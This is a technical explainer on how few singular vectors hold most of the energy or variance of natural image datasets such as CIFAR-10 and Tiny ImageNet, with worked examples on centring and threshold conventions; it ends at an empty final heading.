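# How Few Directions Hold Most of the Variation in Natural Image Datasets, and Why It Matters for Learning

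## What does it mean for a set of images to be low-dimensional?

A digital image is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. In machine learning, a set of images is called low-dimensional when each image can be described accurately with far fewer numbers than it has pixels. This can mean that the points lie close to a flat surface, such as a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional counterpart, or that they lie close to a curved one. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, tests for the flat case directly. The claim that the surface is curved, called the manifold hypothesis, is much harder to test, and it is the one researchers usually have in mind when they explain why neural networks can learn from images at all.

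### From pictures to a matrix

CIFAR-10, a common test set for image classifiers, has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes binary files that list the 1,024 red values first, row by row, then the green, then the blue. Read in that order, the numbers form a vector, or equally a point in a space with 3,072 axes. The number of axes is the ambient dimension, d.

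Stacking the vectors of N images as rows gives the data matrix X, with N rows and d columns. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has about 154 million entries. Flattening discards the layout of the picture. Entries 1 and 33 of a row are vertical neighbours, and entries 1, 1,025 and 2,049 are the three colour values of one pixel, but the matrix does not record these relationships. The order of the columns does not matter for what follows, as long as it is the same for every image, because reordering them only relabels the axes.

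In *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) compare natural images with television static. Each frame of static is roughly a random draw from the cube of all possible images. In principle a frame could come out as a photograph, but a viewer could watch for a thousand years and never see one. Natural images therefore fill a vanishingly small part of the cube, though this alone does not tell us what shape that part has.

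### Singular vectors and energy

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a product of three:

X = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, v₁, v₂, …, are perpendicular unit vectors in pixel space. Each has d entries, so we can view it as a 32 × 32 picture. The columns of U are also perpendicular unit vectors, with one entry per image. Σ is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Every image in the dataset is a weighted sum of the same pictures v₁, v₂, …, and σᵢ² is the sum of the squared weights on vᵢ over all images.

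The energy of the data matrix is the sum of its squared entries. Turning the axes does not change the length of any vector, so adding up squared weights gives the same total as adding up squared pixel values. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the short algebraic proof: the energy equals the sum of the squared singular values. The first k directions therefore hold a definite share of it:

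E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

E(k) starts near zero or well above it, depending on the data, and rises to 1. The smallest k for which E(k) reaches 0.95 is called k95, and k99 and k99.9 are defined the same way for 0.99 and 0.999. These counts mean little unless they are compared with d. *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?* (Zeno, Ongie and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical study of denoising networks, therefore reports its counts for several image datasets as a share of all the singular values.

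### Three images of two pixels

Take three images with two pixels each: (1,1), (2,2) and (3,2). The energy is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 23. To get the singular values by hand, form XᵀX, the table of products between pixel columns:

XᵀX = [14 11; 11 9]

Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. They add up to 14 + 9 = 23 and multiply to 14 × 9 − 11 × 11 = 5, so they solve λ² − 23λ + 5 = 0. The solutions are about 22.78 and 0.22. One direction holds 22.78/23, or 99.0%, of the energy, so k95 and k99 are both 1, and k99.9 is 2.

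The first direction is v₁ ≈ (0.78, 0.62), which leans slightly towards the first pixel because the third image does. The second direction, at right angles to the first, is v₂ ≈ (0.62, −0.78).

| Image | Weight on v₁ | Weight on v₂ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.41 | −0.16 | 2 |
| (2,2) | 2.81 | −0.32 | 8 |
| (3,2) | 3.59 | 0.31 | 13 |
| Sum of squares | 22.78 | 0.22 | 23 |

Rebuilding the images from only the first column of weights gives roughly (1.10, 0.88), (2.20, 1.75) and (2.81, 2.24). The squared errors add up to 0.22, which equals the energy of the omitted second direction.

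No other single direction holds more of the energy than v₁. The first pixel's axis holds 14/23, or 61%, and the diagonal, which passes through two of the three images, holds 22.5/23, or 97.8%. In general, the energy along any direction w of length one is a weighted average of the σᵢ², where the weight on σᵢ² is the squared cosine of the angle between w and vᵢ. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, σ₁², which is the energy along v₁. For k perpendicular directions, the total energy is a weighted sum of the σᵢ², where each weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to k. This sum is largest when the k largest values get full weight, as they do for v₁, …, vₖ.

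A closely related result concerns approximating matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is also the dimension of the flat space its rows span. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, were motivated by factor theory in psychology, which tries to account for many measurements with a few underlying factors. They found that keeping the first k terms of the decomposition gives the rank-k matrix closest to the original in squared error, and the error is the energy in the dropped terms. So 1 − E(k) is the smallest share of the energy that any rank-k copy of the dataset can lose. A k99 of 300 would mean that 300 fixed pictures, with 300 weights per image, can reproduce the whole dataset with a total squared error of at most 1% of its energy, and that 299 cannot.

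That describes the total over the whole set, so some images can be approximated much less accurately than others. An error of a given size also counts the same in a bright image as in a dim one.

### The same thing under another name

Most people know this calculation as principal component analysis, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1901. It adds one step, first subtracting the average image from every image (centring), so that E(k) becomes a share of variance, which statisticians call the explained variance, instead of a share of energy. Bandeira and colleagues derive the method in two ways, by finding the flat surface closest to the data and by finding the projection that keeps the most variance, and show that both give the same directions.

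The widely used Python library scikit-learn returns each component's share of the variance as `explained_variance_ratio_`. It also accepts a fraction between 0 and 1 in place of a number of components, so entering 0.95 gives the centred version of k95.

Writers often treat the share of energy and the share of variance as the same. *Dimension reduction*, a section of an online textbook on numerical computing, defines E(k) as above, without centring, and gives "variance" as the statistical word for energy. This is correct only if the average image is zero. The average of raw photographs is not zero, because pixel values are never negative, so a reader comparing two published percentages has to check which share each author computed.

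### Exact rank and approximate rank

If the third image had been (3,3), all three points would lie on one line through the origin, so the second singular value would be zero and the matrix would have rank 1. Changing one pixel from 3 to 2 raises the rank to 2, as a larger change would, but it barely changes the energy share.

Exact rank is nearly useless for real photographs because sensor noise and rounding put a little energy into every direction. The data matrix of a large dataset will therefore almost always have full rank, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The useful notion is approximately low rank, meaning that k99 is a small share of d, whatever the exact rank. Buchanan and colleagues model each image as a point on a flat d′-dimensional surface plus a small error, with d′ much smaller than d. They suggest that about 20 dimensions leave only small errors for the handwritten digits of MNIST,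 which have 784 pixels each. They do not specify how small, and the number of dimensions needed depends heavily on the error allowed.

There is also no natural cutoff for how many directions to count. People often plot the squared singular values in decreasing order and look for an elbow, a point after which the values form a low, flat tail. Bandeira and colleagues did this for MNIST and found no well-defined elbow, which they say often happens in practice. The 95% and 99% thresholds are conventions, and reporting more than one is an easy way to show how much the result depends on the choice.

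The opposite of low rank is data whose energy spreads evenly across all directions. This would happen if the 3,072 pixel values were independent random numbers with mean zero and equal spread. With far more images than pixels, k95 would then be close to 95% of d, or about 2,900 directions.

### Flat and curved

Everything so far concerns flat surfaces, but a dataset can be simple without being flat. An example is a set of 1,024 greyscale pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, each all black except for one white pixel in a different position. Two numbers, the row and column of the white pixel, describe any picture in the set. But the data matrix has a single 1 in each row and each column, so all its singular values equal 1 and k95 is 973 out of 1,024. By the energy measure, this dataset looks as structureless as noise. If the dot slides smoothly, sharing its brightness between neighbouring pixels, the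 pictures trace out a two-dimensional surface that bends through all 1,024 dimensions.

Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, meaning that it may curve but close up looks like flat space of some fixed dimension. That dimension, here two, is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Points that lie in a flat k-dimensional space have intrinsic dimension at most k, but as the example of the dot shows, points with intrinsic dimension k need not lie in a flat k-dimensional space.

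*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) uses a less artificial example, a set of 698 greyscale images of a sculpted face. Each image is 64 × 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. The images differ only in camera position, which takes two numbers to describe, and lighting, which takes one, so the intrinsic dimension is usually taken to be three.

The manifold hypothesis, which generalises from cases like this, is that high-dimensional data "tend to lie near a low dimensional manifold" (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, 2013). The paper adds that principal component analysis works well for data near a flat subspace and badly for data near a curved manifold. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-light photographs, relates the dimension of the manifold to the number of independent factors of variation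 in the data.

The set of photographs is plausibly curved. A flat subspace contains the average of any two of its points, so if the set of face pictures were flat, averaging two faces pixel by pixel would give a third face. The result usually looks more like a double exposure. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about interpolation, and also warns that machine learning uses the word "manifold" loosely, without the conditions mathematicians require. Whether measured energy shares are evidence for the manifold hypothesis is a separate question, and the dot example already suggests that the two don't always agree.

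### The rank of one picture

Another measurement is also called "the rank of an image" and also uses the singular value decomposition, so it is easy to confuse with the one above. A greyscale picture is already a matrix of pixels, so it can be decomposed on its own. The singular vectors are then brightness profiles along the rows and columns of that picture, not whole pictures common to a dataset. Low rank means that the picture is close to a sum of a few simple patterns, each a column profile multiplied by a row profile.

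Bandeira and colleagues use singular value decomposition to compress a 1,224 × 1,632 pixel photograph of a garden, decomposing each colour channel separately. Ten terms per channel reproduce the main features, with visible stripes and smears, and a hundred give a copy that is hard to tell from the original at first glance. By their storage formula, these copies need about 1.4% and 14% as many numbers as the original, though their text gives slightly lower figures of under 1% and 10%.

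Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, use the same single-image decomposition to study classifiers. They reduce each colour channel of each test image to its first k terms and record how often a trained network's prediction stays the same as for the full image. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the accuracy levels off at about k = 15. Here k can be at most 32, the image width, so this 15 is not comparable to a k95 counted out of 3,072.

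The ranks of individual images don't determine the rank of the dataset, or vice versa. Each white-dot picture has rank 1 as a matrix, since one row profile and one column profile are enough to describe it, yet together the pictures form a dataset of rank 1,024. A thousand copies of one detailed photograph, differing only in brightness, form a dataset of rank 1, even though the photograph itself may have full rank.

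## How few singular vectors hold most of the energy of common image datasets?

Zeno and colleagues computed the singular vectors of four image datasets. In each dataset, fewer than 2% of the singular vectors hold 95% of the energy. Reaching 99% takes anywhere from under 2% to almost a quarter of them, depending on the dataset.

### The four datasets

*AdaOja* (2019), a paper on computing principal components from a stream of data, reports that the CIFAR-10 photographs come from Tiny Images, a larger collection of 32 × 32 pictures.

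*CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) presents CINIC-10 as an extended replacement for CIFAR-10. The dataset combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same 32 × 32 size. ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs. According to *Tom* (2021), a paper on a training algorithm, CINIC-10 contains 60,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 210,000 from ImageNet, in ten classes and three equal splits.

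Tiny ImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes, with 500 images each, according to *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* (2017). Its images are 64 × 64 pixels in colour, so d is 12,288. Zeno and colleagues used it instead of ImageNet because its lower resolution makes the decomposition feasible. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, XᵀX would have about 23 billion entries, compared with 151 million for Tiny ImageNet.

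The BSD set comes from a benchmark for denoising, the removal of random noise from pictures. It has 204,800 patches, each 40 × 40 pixels, from 400 photographs. Zeno and colleagues do not state whether the patches are in colour. They give the dimension of a related set of BSD photographs as 481 × 321, with no factor of three for colour channels, so the counts below assume greyscale patches with d = 1,600. Each photograph supplies 512 patches on average, which together have over five times as many pixels as a 481 × 321 photograph, so many of the patches must overlap if the photographs are that size.

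### The counts

| Dataset | d | 95% of energy | 99% of energy | 99.9% of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.8% (25) | 7.5% (230) | 30% (922) |
| CINIC-10 | 3,072 | 1% (31) | 23% (707) | 41% (1,260) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 1.6% (197) | 20% (2,458) | 36% (4,424) |
| BSD patches | 1,600 | 0.1% (2) | 1.6% (26) | 4.5% (72) |

The percentages come from Zeno and colleagues. Each of the four datasets has more images than pixel values per image, so it has d singular values, and the counts in brackets are the percentages multiplied by d. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded. For the BSD patches, one direction is 0.06% of the total and two are 0.13%, so the 0.1% in the table could be either one or two directions.

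Zeno and colleagues compiled the table to support an assumption in one of their theorems about denoisers, that the training images lie in a linear subspace. Their only comment on the table is that all four datasets are approximately low rank. That description clearly fits CIFAR-10 and the BSD patches, but it fits CINIC-10 and Tiny ImageNet less well, since capturing 99% of their energy takes at least a fifth of the directions.

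### Compared with noise

If energy were spread evenly across the singular vectors, k95 would be 2,919 for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, 11,674 for Tiny ImageNet and 1,520 for the BSD patches. CIFAR-10 needs less than a hundredth of that number. At the 99% level, CINIC-10 is the least concentrated dataset, but its 707 vectors are still less than a quarter of the 3,042 that an even spread would require.

Random images with independent pixel values spread their energy almost evenly across directions, but not exactly, because chance gives any finite sample more energy in some directions than in others. For 50,000 images with 3,072 independent Gaussian values each, random matrix theory gives a k95 of about 2,830, or 92% of d. The unevenness grows as the number of images falls, so a fair comparison needs a random matrix of the same shape as the real dataset.

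*On the Convergence Analysis of Muon* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the singular values of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 training images, arranged as a 3,072 × 1,000 matrix, with those of a Gaussian matrix of the same size. The CIFAR-10 values are far more concentrated. The paper's theory predicts that Muon, a method for updating a network's weights during training, has an advantage over ordinary gradient descent when the data matrix has a concentrated spectrum. The paper does not report how many singular vectors hold most of the energy, but a matrix of this shape has at most 1,000 nonzero singular values, and in theory the Gaussian matrix has a k95 of roughly 840.

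For 1,000 MNIST digits, the total energy is 1.41 times the energy along the top singular vector, so that one direction holds 71% of the total. For a Gaussian matrix of the same size, the ratio is 224 and the top direction holds 0.45%. Much of the 71% probably comes from the average digit image, which centring the data would remove.

### How the energy runs out

The CIFAR-10 row of the table splits the 3,072 directions into four bands:

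| Share of energy | Number of directions | Average energy per direction, relative to an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| First 95% | 25 | 117 times |
| Next 4% | 205 | 0.6 times |
| Next 0.9% | 692 | 0.04 times |
| Last 0.1% | 2,150 | about 1/700 |

After the first 25 directions, a typical direction holds less than an equal share of the energy. The bottom 70% of directions together hold a thousandth of it.

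Energy is a squared quantity, so a copy of the dataset that keeps 95% of the energy still has a typical error of √0.05, or 22%, of the root-mean-square pixel value. The typical error is 10% at 99% of the energy and about 3% at 99.9%. Using 25 weights per image therefore gives only a crude copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a copy with errors of a few per cent needs about 900 weights.

Other image datasets also have a few very strong directions followed by a long tail. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses an analysis of the eigenvalues of XᵀX, divided by the number of images, for several datasets. About ten eigenvalues are large. In the bulk that follows, the i-th eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−1−α), with α at most 1/2 for every real dataset analyzed. Uncorrelated Gaussian data have a quite different spectrum.

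If this power law held all the way down, the energy beyond direction k would shrink like k^(−α). With α = 1/2, cutting that energy to a tenth would take a hundred times as many directions. CIFAR-10 needs only four times as many to go from 1% to 0.1%, so its spectrum must drop faster towards the end. Some of this faster drop is unavoidable because there are only 3,072 directions. The power law is better treated as a description of the middle of the spectrum. *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026), which fits power laws to patches from CIFAR-10 and other photographs, works with ranks 8 to 192 out of 768 for 16 × 16 colour patches, leaving out the seven strongest directions as well as the far tail.

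The strongest directions turn out to be simple pictures. Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, cropped each to its labelled object and resized the crops to 40 × 40 pixels, which makes d 4,800. After centring, the top five directions together explain about 40% of the variance:

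- The first, with about 24% on its own, separates dark images from bright ones.
- The second separates dark objects on a bright background from the reverse.
- The third compares the brightness of the upper and lower parts of the image.
- The fourth runs from orange to sky blue and explains 3.3%.
- The fifth compares left with right.

The twelfth direction, which runs from violet to green, still explains 1.24% of the variance. The sixth to the eleventh must each explain at least that much, so the top twelve together explain at least 48%.

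*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72% of the variance. Both results are shares of variance, not energy, so they are well below the energy shares that Zeno and colleagues report for similar numbers of directions.

### Why CINIC-10 needs three times as many directions as CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 need similar numbers of directions to hold 95% of the energy, 25 and 31 respectively. To hold 99%, CIFAR-10 needs 230 and CINIC-10 needs 707. The images in both datasets are the same size, and CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10.

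The larger number of images does not explain the gap, because once a dataset has many more images than pixel values, adding more images of the same kind barely changes the energy shares.

Mixing two sources cannot by itself explain CINIC-10's larger k99 either. The 230 directions that hold 99% of the energy of the CIFAR-10 images, combined with the directions that hold 99% of the energy of the ImageNet images, hold at least 99% of the energy of the whole dataset. So k99 for CINIC-10 is at most 230 plus k99 for its ImageNet part. Since k99 for CINIC-10 is about 707, the ImageNet part must need at least about 477 directions by itself, more than twice as many as CIFAR-10.

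The shrunken ImageNet pictures therefore have more of their energy in the weaker directions than CIFAR-10 pictures do. Tiny ImageNet, which also comes from ImageNet, is consistent with this. In Tiny ImageNet, 20% of the singular vectors hold 99% of the energy, and 36% hold 99.9%. These shares are closer to those of CINIC-10 (23% and 41%) than to those of CIFAR-10 (7.5% and 30%), although Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels.

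The reason the ImageNet pictures differ is less clear. The shrinking method may be responsible, because a method that blurs an image as it shrinks it removes fine detail, and with it energy from the tail. The CIFAR-10 pictures were shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels by a different process, for Tiny Images. *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets* compares shrinking methods by training classifiers on the shrunken images, on the expectation that methods that lose less information will give lower errors. Alternatively, ImageNet photographs may be more varied or more cluttered. Blurring fits the near tie at 95% somewhat better, because it mostly affects weak directions, but this explanation is a guess. Zeno and colleagues do not discuss the gap. Decomposing the two parts of CINIC-10 separately, and then repeating the ImageNet part with a smoother shrinking method, would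 probably show which explanation is right.

### One class at a time

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, built a separate data matrix for each class, with 5,000 images in each. They then counted the singular values that account for 99% of the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the energy. Besides CIFAR-10 and MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. These are the counts for most classes:

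| Dataset | d | Directions per class for 99% | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 60–120 | 2–4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 40–80 | 5–10% |
| MNIST | 784 | 115–155 | 15–20% |

Only one class, in Fashion-MNIST, falls clearly outside its range. If Xu and colleagues applied the 99% threshold to the norm without squaring it, they captured only 98% of the energy, and k99 as defined here would be somewhat higher.

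A single CIFAR-10 class therefore needs fewer directions than the 230 that Zeno and colleagues found for the whole dataset. If the ten classes lay in mutually perpendicular subspaces, the whole dataset would need about as many directions as all the classes together, between 600 and 1,200. It needs only 230, so the classes must share, or nearly share, most of their dominant directions. The doubt about squaring does not weaken this conclusion, because higher per-class counts would make the sum larger. Xu and colleagues model a dataset as a union of subspaces, one for each class, and their theory assumes two subspaces that meet only at the origin. The real class subspaces may also meet only at the origin, but they must lie close together.

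The MNIST row is more surprising, because a class of black-and-white digits needs more directions than a class of colour photographs with almost four times as many pixel values. Low rank therefore does not mean that images look simple. This is probably because pen strokes have sharp edges and shift position from one image to the next, a little like the white dot that moves across a black square, while photographs at this size are mostly smooth areas of colour. One digit class needs over a hundred directions to bring the error down to 1% of the energy, so the 20 or so dimensions that Buchanan and colleagues suggest for MNIST must leave an error well above 1%.

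### Small patches

The BSD patches have by far the lowest counts in the table from Zeno and colleagues, with one or two directions for 95% of the energy and 72 for 99.9%. Unlike the other three sets, they are pieces of photographs, not whole scenes. A 40 × 40 patch covers about 1% of a 481 × 321 photograph, so many patches probably show part of a single surface, such as sky or a wall. A CIFAR-10 image fits a whole object and its background into fewer pixels. The one or two directions that hold 95% of the energy in the patches presumably capture little more than a patch's brightness.

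In *Patch-PODiff-ViT*, Jadhav, French and colleagues (2026) build a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They describe each image patch by its weights on a few principal components instead of by its pixels. They cut 256 × 256 face photographs from the FFHQ dataset into 16 × 16 patches and centred the patches. The median number of components needed is 5 for 95% of the variance and 26 for 99%, and no patch needs more than 32 for 99%. A 16 × 16 colour patch has 768 values, so 26 components are 3.4% of d.

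The same analysis covers other kinds of images, again with 16 × 16 patches but only one value per pixel, so d is 256. Maps of sea surface temperature from an ocean model need 2 components for 99% of the variance, and chest X-rays need 11. Synthetic maps of a substance in a fast-moving fluid, where sharp fronts form, need 150. So grid-like data can be far from low rank even in small patches.

Jadhav and colleagues also tested how the choice of threshold affects their model, which sharpens low-resolution faces. They trained versions that kept 99%, 95% or 90% of the patch variance. On pixel values between 0 and 1, the typical error nearly doubled from 0.0109 at 99% to 0.0214 at 95%, but was only slightly higher at 90%, at 0.0223. Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images as a group are from real ones (lower is better), instead rose only from 9.17 at 99% to 9.54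 at 95%, then jumped to 27.92 at 90%.

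## How far do the percentages depend on how they are computed?

The percentages can change a great deal with the method, even for the same images. In CIFAR-10, the 25 or so directions that hold 95% of the energy hold only about 77% of the variance, and it takes more than 200 directions to reach 95% of the variance. The difference is entirely due to subtracting the average image, which is done for variance but not for energy. Other choices, such as whether to square the singular values and how many images to use, can also change the number of directions needed by a factor of several.

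### Subtracting the average

The three two-pixel images (1,1), (2,2) and (3,2) show the effect of centring on a small scale. Their average is (2, 1.67). Subtracting it leaves (−1, −0.67), (0, 0.33) and (1, 0.33), with a total energy of 2.67 instead of 23. The table of products between pixel columns becomes

[2 1; 1 0.67]

and its eigenvalues are about 2.54 and 0.13. The top direction now holds 2.54/2.67, or 95.1%, compared with 99.0% before, and k99 rises from 1 to 2.

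The missing 20.33 is the energy of three copies of the average, (2, 1.67), since 3 × (4 + 2.78) = 20.33. Honeine (2014), in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*, proves that, in general, centring removes exactly N‖μ‖² of energy, where N is the number of images and ‖μ‖ is the length of the average image. Without centring, most of this energy usually ends up in the first direction. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, describe the first singular value as absorbing the mean.

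Many people skip centring without meaning to. Kim and You point out that the covariance function in the programming language R centres the data automatically, but anyone using the singular value decomposition has to centre the data separately. Two scripts meant to do the same analysis can therefore give different results. When they tried both methods on the iris data, which has four measurements from each of 150 flowers, the two plots looked similar, but most of the points were in different positions.

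Leaving the average in can be justified. Honeine notes that many researchers prefer uncentred data, partly because the data's distance from the origin can be informative. The theorem that Zeno and colleagues wanted to support also concerns a linear subspace, which passes through the origin, and the uncentred decomposition is the one that tests for that.

### Converting the CIFAR-10 figures

Zeno and colleagues do not mention centring. The evidence that they left the average in is indirect, but it is strong.

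It starts with the average colour. Training code for CIFAR-10 commonly scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, then standardises them using channel means of about 0.491, 0.482 and 0.447 and standard deviations of about 0.247, 0.244 and 0.262. The average squared value in a channel is the square of its mean plus its variance:

| Channel | Mean squared | Variance | Average squared value |
|---|---|---|---|
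| Red | 0.241 | 0.061 | 0.302 |
| Green | 0.233 | 0.059 | 0.292 |
| Blue | 0.199 | 0.068 | 0.268 |
| Total | 0.673 | 0.189 | 0.862 |

A plain square of the average colour therefore accounts for 0.673/0.862, or 78%, of the energy in CIFAR-10. The average image accounts for slightly more, because its colour varies slightly across the image. Only about 22% of the energy is variance.

Centring cuts the total energy to 21.9% of its uncentred value. If it leaves the error after k directions almost unchanged, that error becomes a larger share of the total. The directions after the first 25 hold 5% of the uncentred energy, so they would hold 5/21.9, or 23%, of the variance, and the first 25 would hold about 77%. Similarly, the 230 directions that hold 99% of the energy would hold about 95.4% of the variance, and the 922 that hold 99.9% would hold about 99.5%.

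Honeine's results show why the tail barely changes. Write R(k) for the energy beyond the first k directions without centring, and Rc(k) for the same quantity with centring. Honeine proves that the two lists of squared singular values interlace, meaning that the j-th centred value lies between the (j+1)-th and the j-th uncentred values. Adding up these inequalities over all j greater than k gives R(k+1) ≤ Rc(k) ≤ R(k), and therefore

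Rc(k) ≤ R(k) ≤ Rc(k−1)

For the same amount of leftover energy, subtracting the mean first changes the number of directions by at most one. Rounding matters more, since the published 0.8% for CIFAR-10 could mean 24, 25 or 26 directions.

Where a dataset falls within this range depends on how its images vary along the average. Kim and You show that if the average points along the first centred direction, the two decompositions differ only in the first singular value and its left singular vector, so R(k) = Rc(k) for every k from 1 up. If the images do not vary along the average, the centred list is the uncentred list with its first entry deleted, and R(k) = Rc(k−1). *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) describes a theoretical model in which this deletion is exact. Photographs are probably closer to the first case. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the first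 centred direction for ImageNet separates dark images from bright ones, so it should be a nearly uniform picture, much like the average photograph.

A common rule of thumb is to skip centring and keep one extra direction to compensate. Kim and You compare the energy in the first k+1 uncentred directions with the energy in the first k centred directions plus the energy of the average. They show that the two differ by less than the largest centred squared singular value when the average is long and points along the first uncentred direction. Honeine's interlacing result does not need that condition and gives a tighter bound, the (k+1)-th centred squared singular value, which is tiny for photographs once k is in the hundreds. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) had already derived exact results and bounds of this kind.

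### Checking the conversion

Two other sources give shares of variance for CIFAR-10. Besides its 72% for the first 16 components, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* reports 98% for the first 512. *CIFAR 10*, a personal code repository, needs 217 components for 95%. Together with the converted figures, they give this sequence:

| Directions | Share of variance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
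| 16 | 72% | *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* |
| 25 | 77% | converted from Zeno and colleagues |
| 217 | 95% | *CIFAR 10* |
| 230 | 95.4% | converted from Zeno and colleagues |
| 512 | 98% | *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* |
| 922 | 99.5% | converted from Zeno and colleagues |

The shares from all three sources fit on one rising curve. The closest comparison is between 217 and 230 directions, where the 13 extra directions add about 0.4 percentage points, or 0.03 each. This is reasonable because it falls between the averages for directions 26 to 230 (about 0.09 points each) and directions 231 to 922 (about 0.006).

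Zeno and colleagues almost certainly did not centre the data, although this is an inference. If their table gave shares of variance, 230 directions would hold 99% of the variance, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* finds only about 98% in the first 512. The repository's count of directions for 95% would also have been about 25, not 217.

In CIFAR-10, 0.8% of the singular vectors hold 95% of the energy, but this is mostly because the average pixel value is well above zero. Variance excludes the average, and about 7% of the singular vectors are needed to hold 95% of it. With 25 directions, or 0.8%, the typical error is about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly half the standard deviation of the pixel values. The share of variance is the better measure of how concentrated the differences between images are, because the average is the same for every image and so cannot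 help to tell them apart.

CINIC-10 contains CIFAR-10 along with similar photographs, so the average image probably holds a similar share of the energy in both datasets. If so, the 707 directions that hold 99% of CINIC-10's energy hold about 95% of its variance.

### Why two directions are enough for the BSD patches

Brightness could keep the k95 of the BSD patches down to one or two directions, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the brightness of a patch averages 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between patches, and pixels vary around their patch's average with a standard deviation of 0.1.

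The energy per pixel is then 0.45² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.2025 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.2525. A single uniform grey picture, with its brightness scaled for each patch, captures the first two terms, which are 96% of the total. Edges and textures make up the other 4%. Centring removes the first term, so the same grey picture accounts for 0.04/0.05, or 80%, of the variance.

Centring removes the average brightness of the whole set but not the differences in brightness between patches. Subtracting each patch's own average brightness would remove those too, leaving the edges and textures, whose spectrum would be much less concentrated.

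### Squares, norms and sums

Not every author applies the threshold to the energy. Some apply it to the Frobenius norm, and others to the plain sum of the singular values. In the two-pixel example without centring, the singular values are 4.77 and 0.47, and the top direction holds a different share under each convention:

| Quantity | Share of the top direction |
|---|---|
| Energy (sum of squares) | 99.0% |
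| Frobenius norm (square root of the energy) | 99.5% |
| Sum of the singular values | 91.1% |

A threshold on the norm is easier to reach than the same threshold on the energy, because 95% of the norm is only about 90% of the energy.

Xu and colleagues count 60 to 120 directions at 99% for most CIFAR-10 classes, while Zeno and colleagues count 230 for the whole dataset. If Xu and colleagues' 99% refers to the unsquared norm, their counts should be compared with the number of directions that hold 98% of the energy of the whole dataset. Zeno and colleagues do not give that number, but interpolating on logarithmic scales between their 25 directions at 95% and 230 at 99% gives about 90. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the spectrum falls faster further out.

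A single class needs about as many directions as all ten classes together if Xu and colleagues did not square the norm, and between a quarter and a half as many if they did. Their description of the method does not make clear which they did. It also includes no centring step, so the average image of each class probably dominates that class's first direction.

Summing the singular values without squaring them has the opposite effect, because the many weak directions then count for much more. To decide how many components to keep when approximating face pictures, Qiao (2014), in *New SVD based initialization strategy for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, adds up the unsquared singular values until they reach 90% of their total, and calls this 90% of the "energy". Qiao decomposes each picture separately, so the resulting ranks, 26 to 37 for five pictures of 92 × 112 pixels, describe single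 images and not a dataset.

A share of the energy can differ greatly from a share of the sum of the singular values. In CIFAR-10, the first 25 directions hold 95% of the energy but only about 30% of the sum of the singular values, by a rough estimate from the published percentages. Someone who reads "90% of the singular values" as a share of energy could be wrong about the number of directions by a factor of ten or more.

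### "For the average vector"

Zeno and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of the energy "for the average vector", which can have three meanings.

The simplest measure is the average energy per image, which is the total energy divided by N. Dividing both the energy in the top k directions and the total energy by N leaves their ratio unchanged, so the share is still E(k).

The phrase could also mean the average of the shares computed for each image. A dim image then counts as much as a bright one, whereas in E(k) a bright image counts for more. In the two-pixel example, the top direction holds 98.8%, 98.8% and 99.3% of the energy of the three images. The average is 98.9%, compared with 99.0% for the whole set. The difference would be larger in a dataset whose dim images looked very different from its bright ones.

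Finally, it could mean the energy of the average image. This does not fit the table, which gives 25 directions for 95% in CIFAR-10. The first uncentred direction almost always lies close to the average image, so one or two directions would hold 95% of its energy. Average energy per image is the most natural reading.

### Too few images

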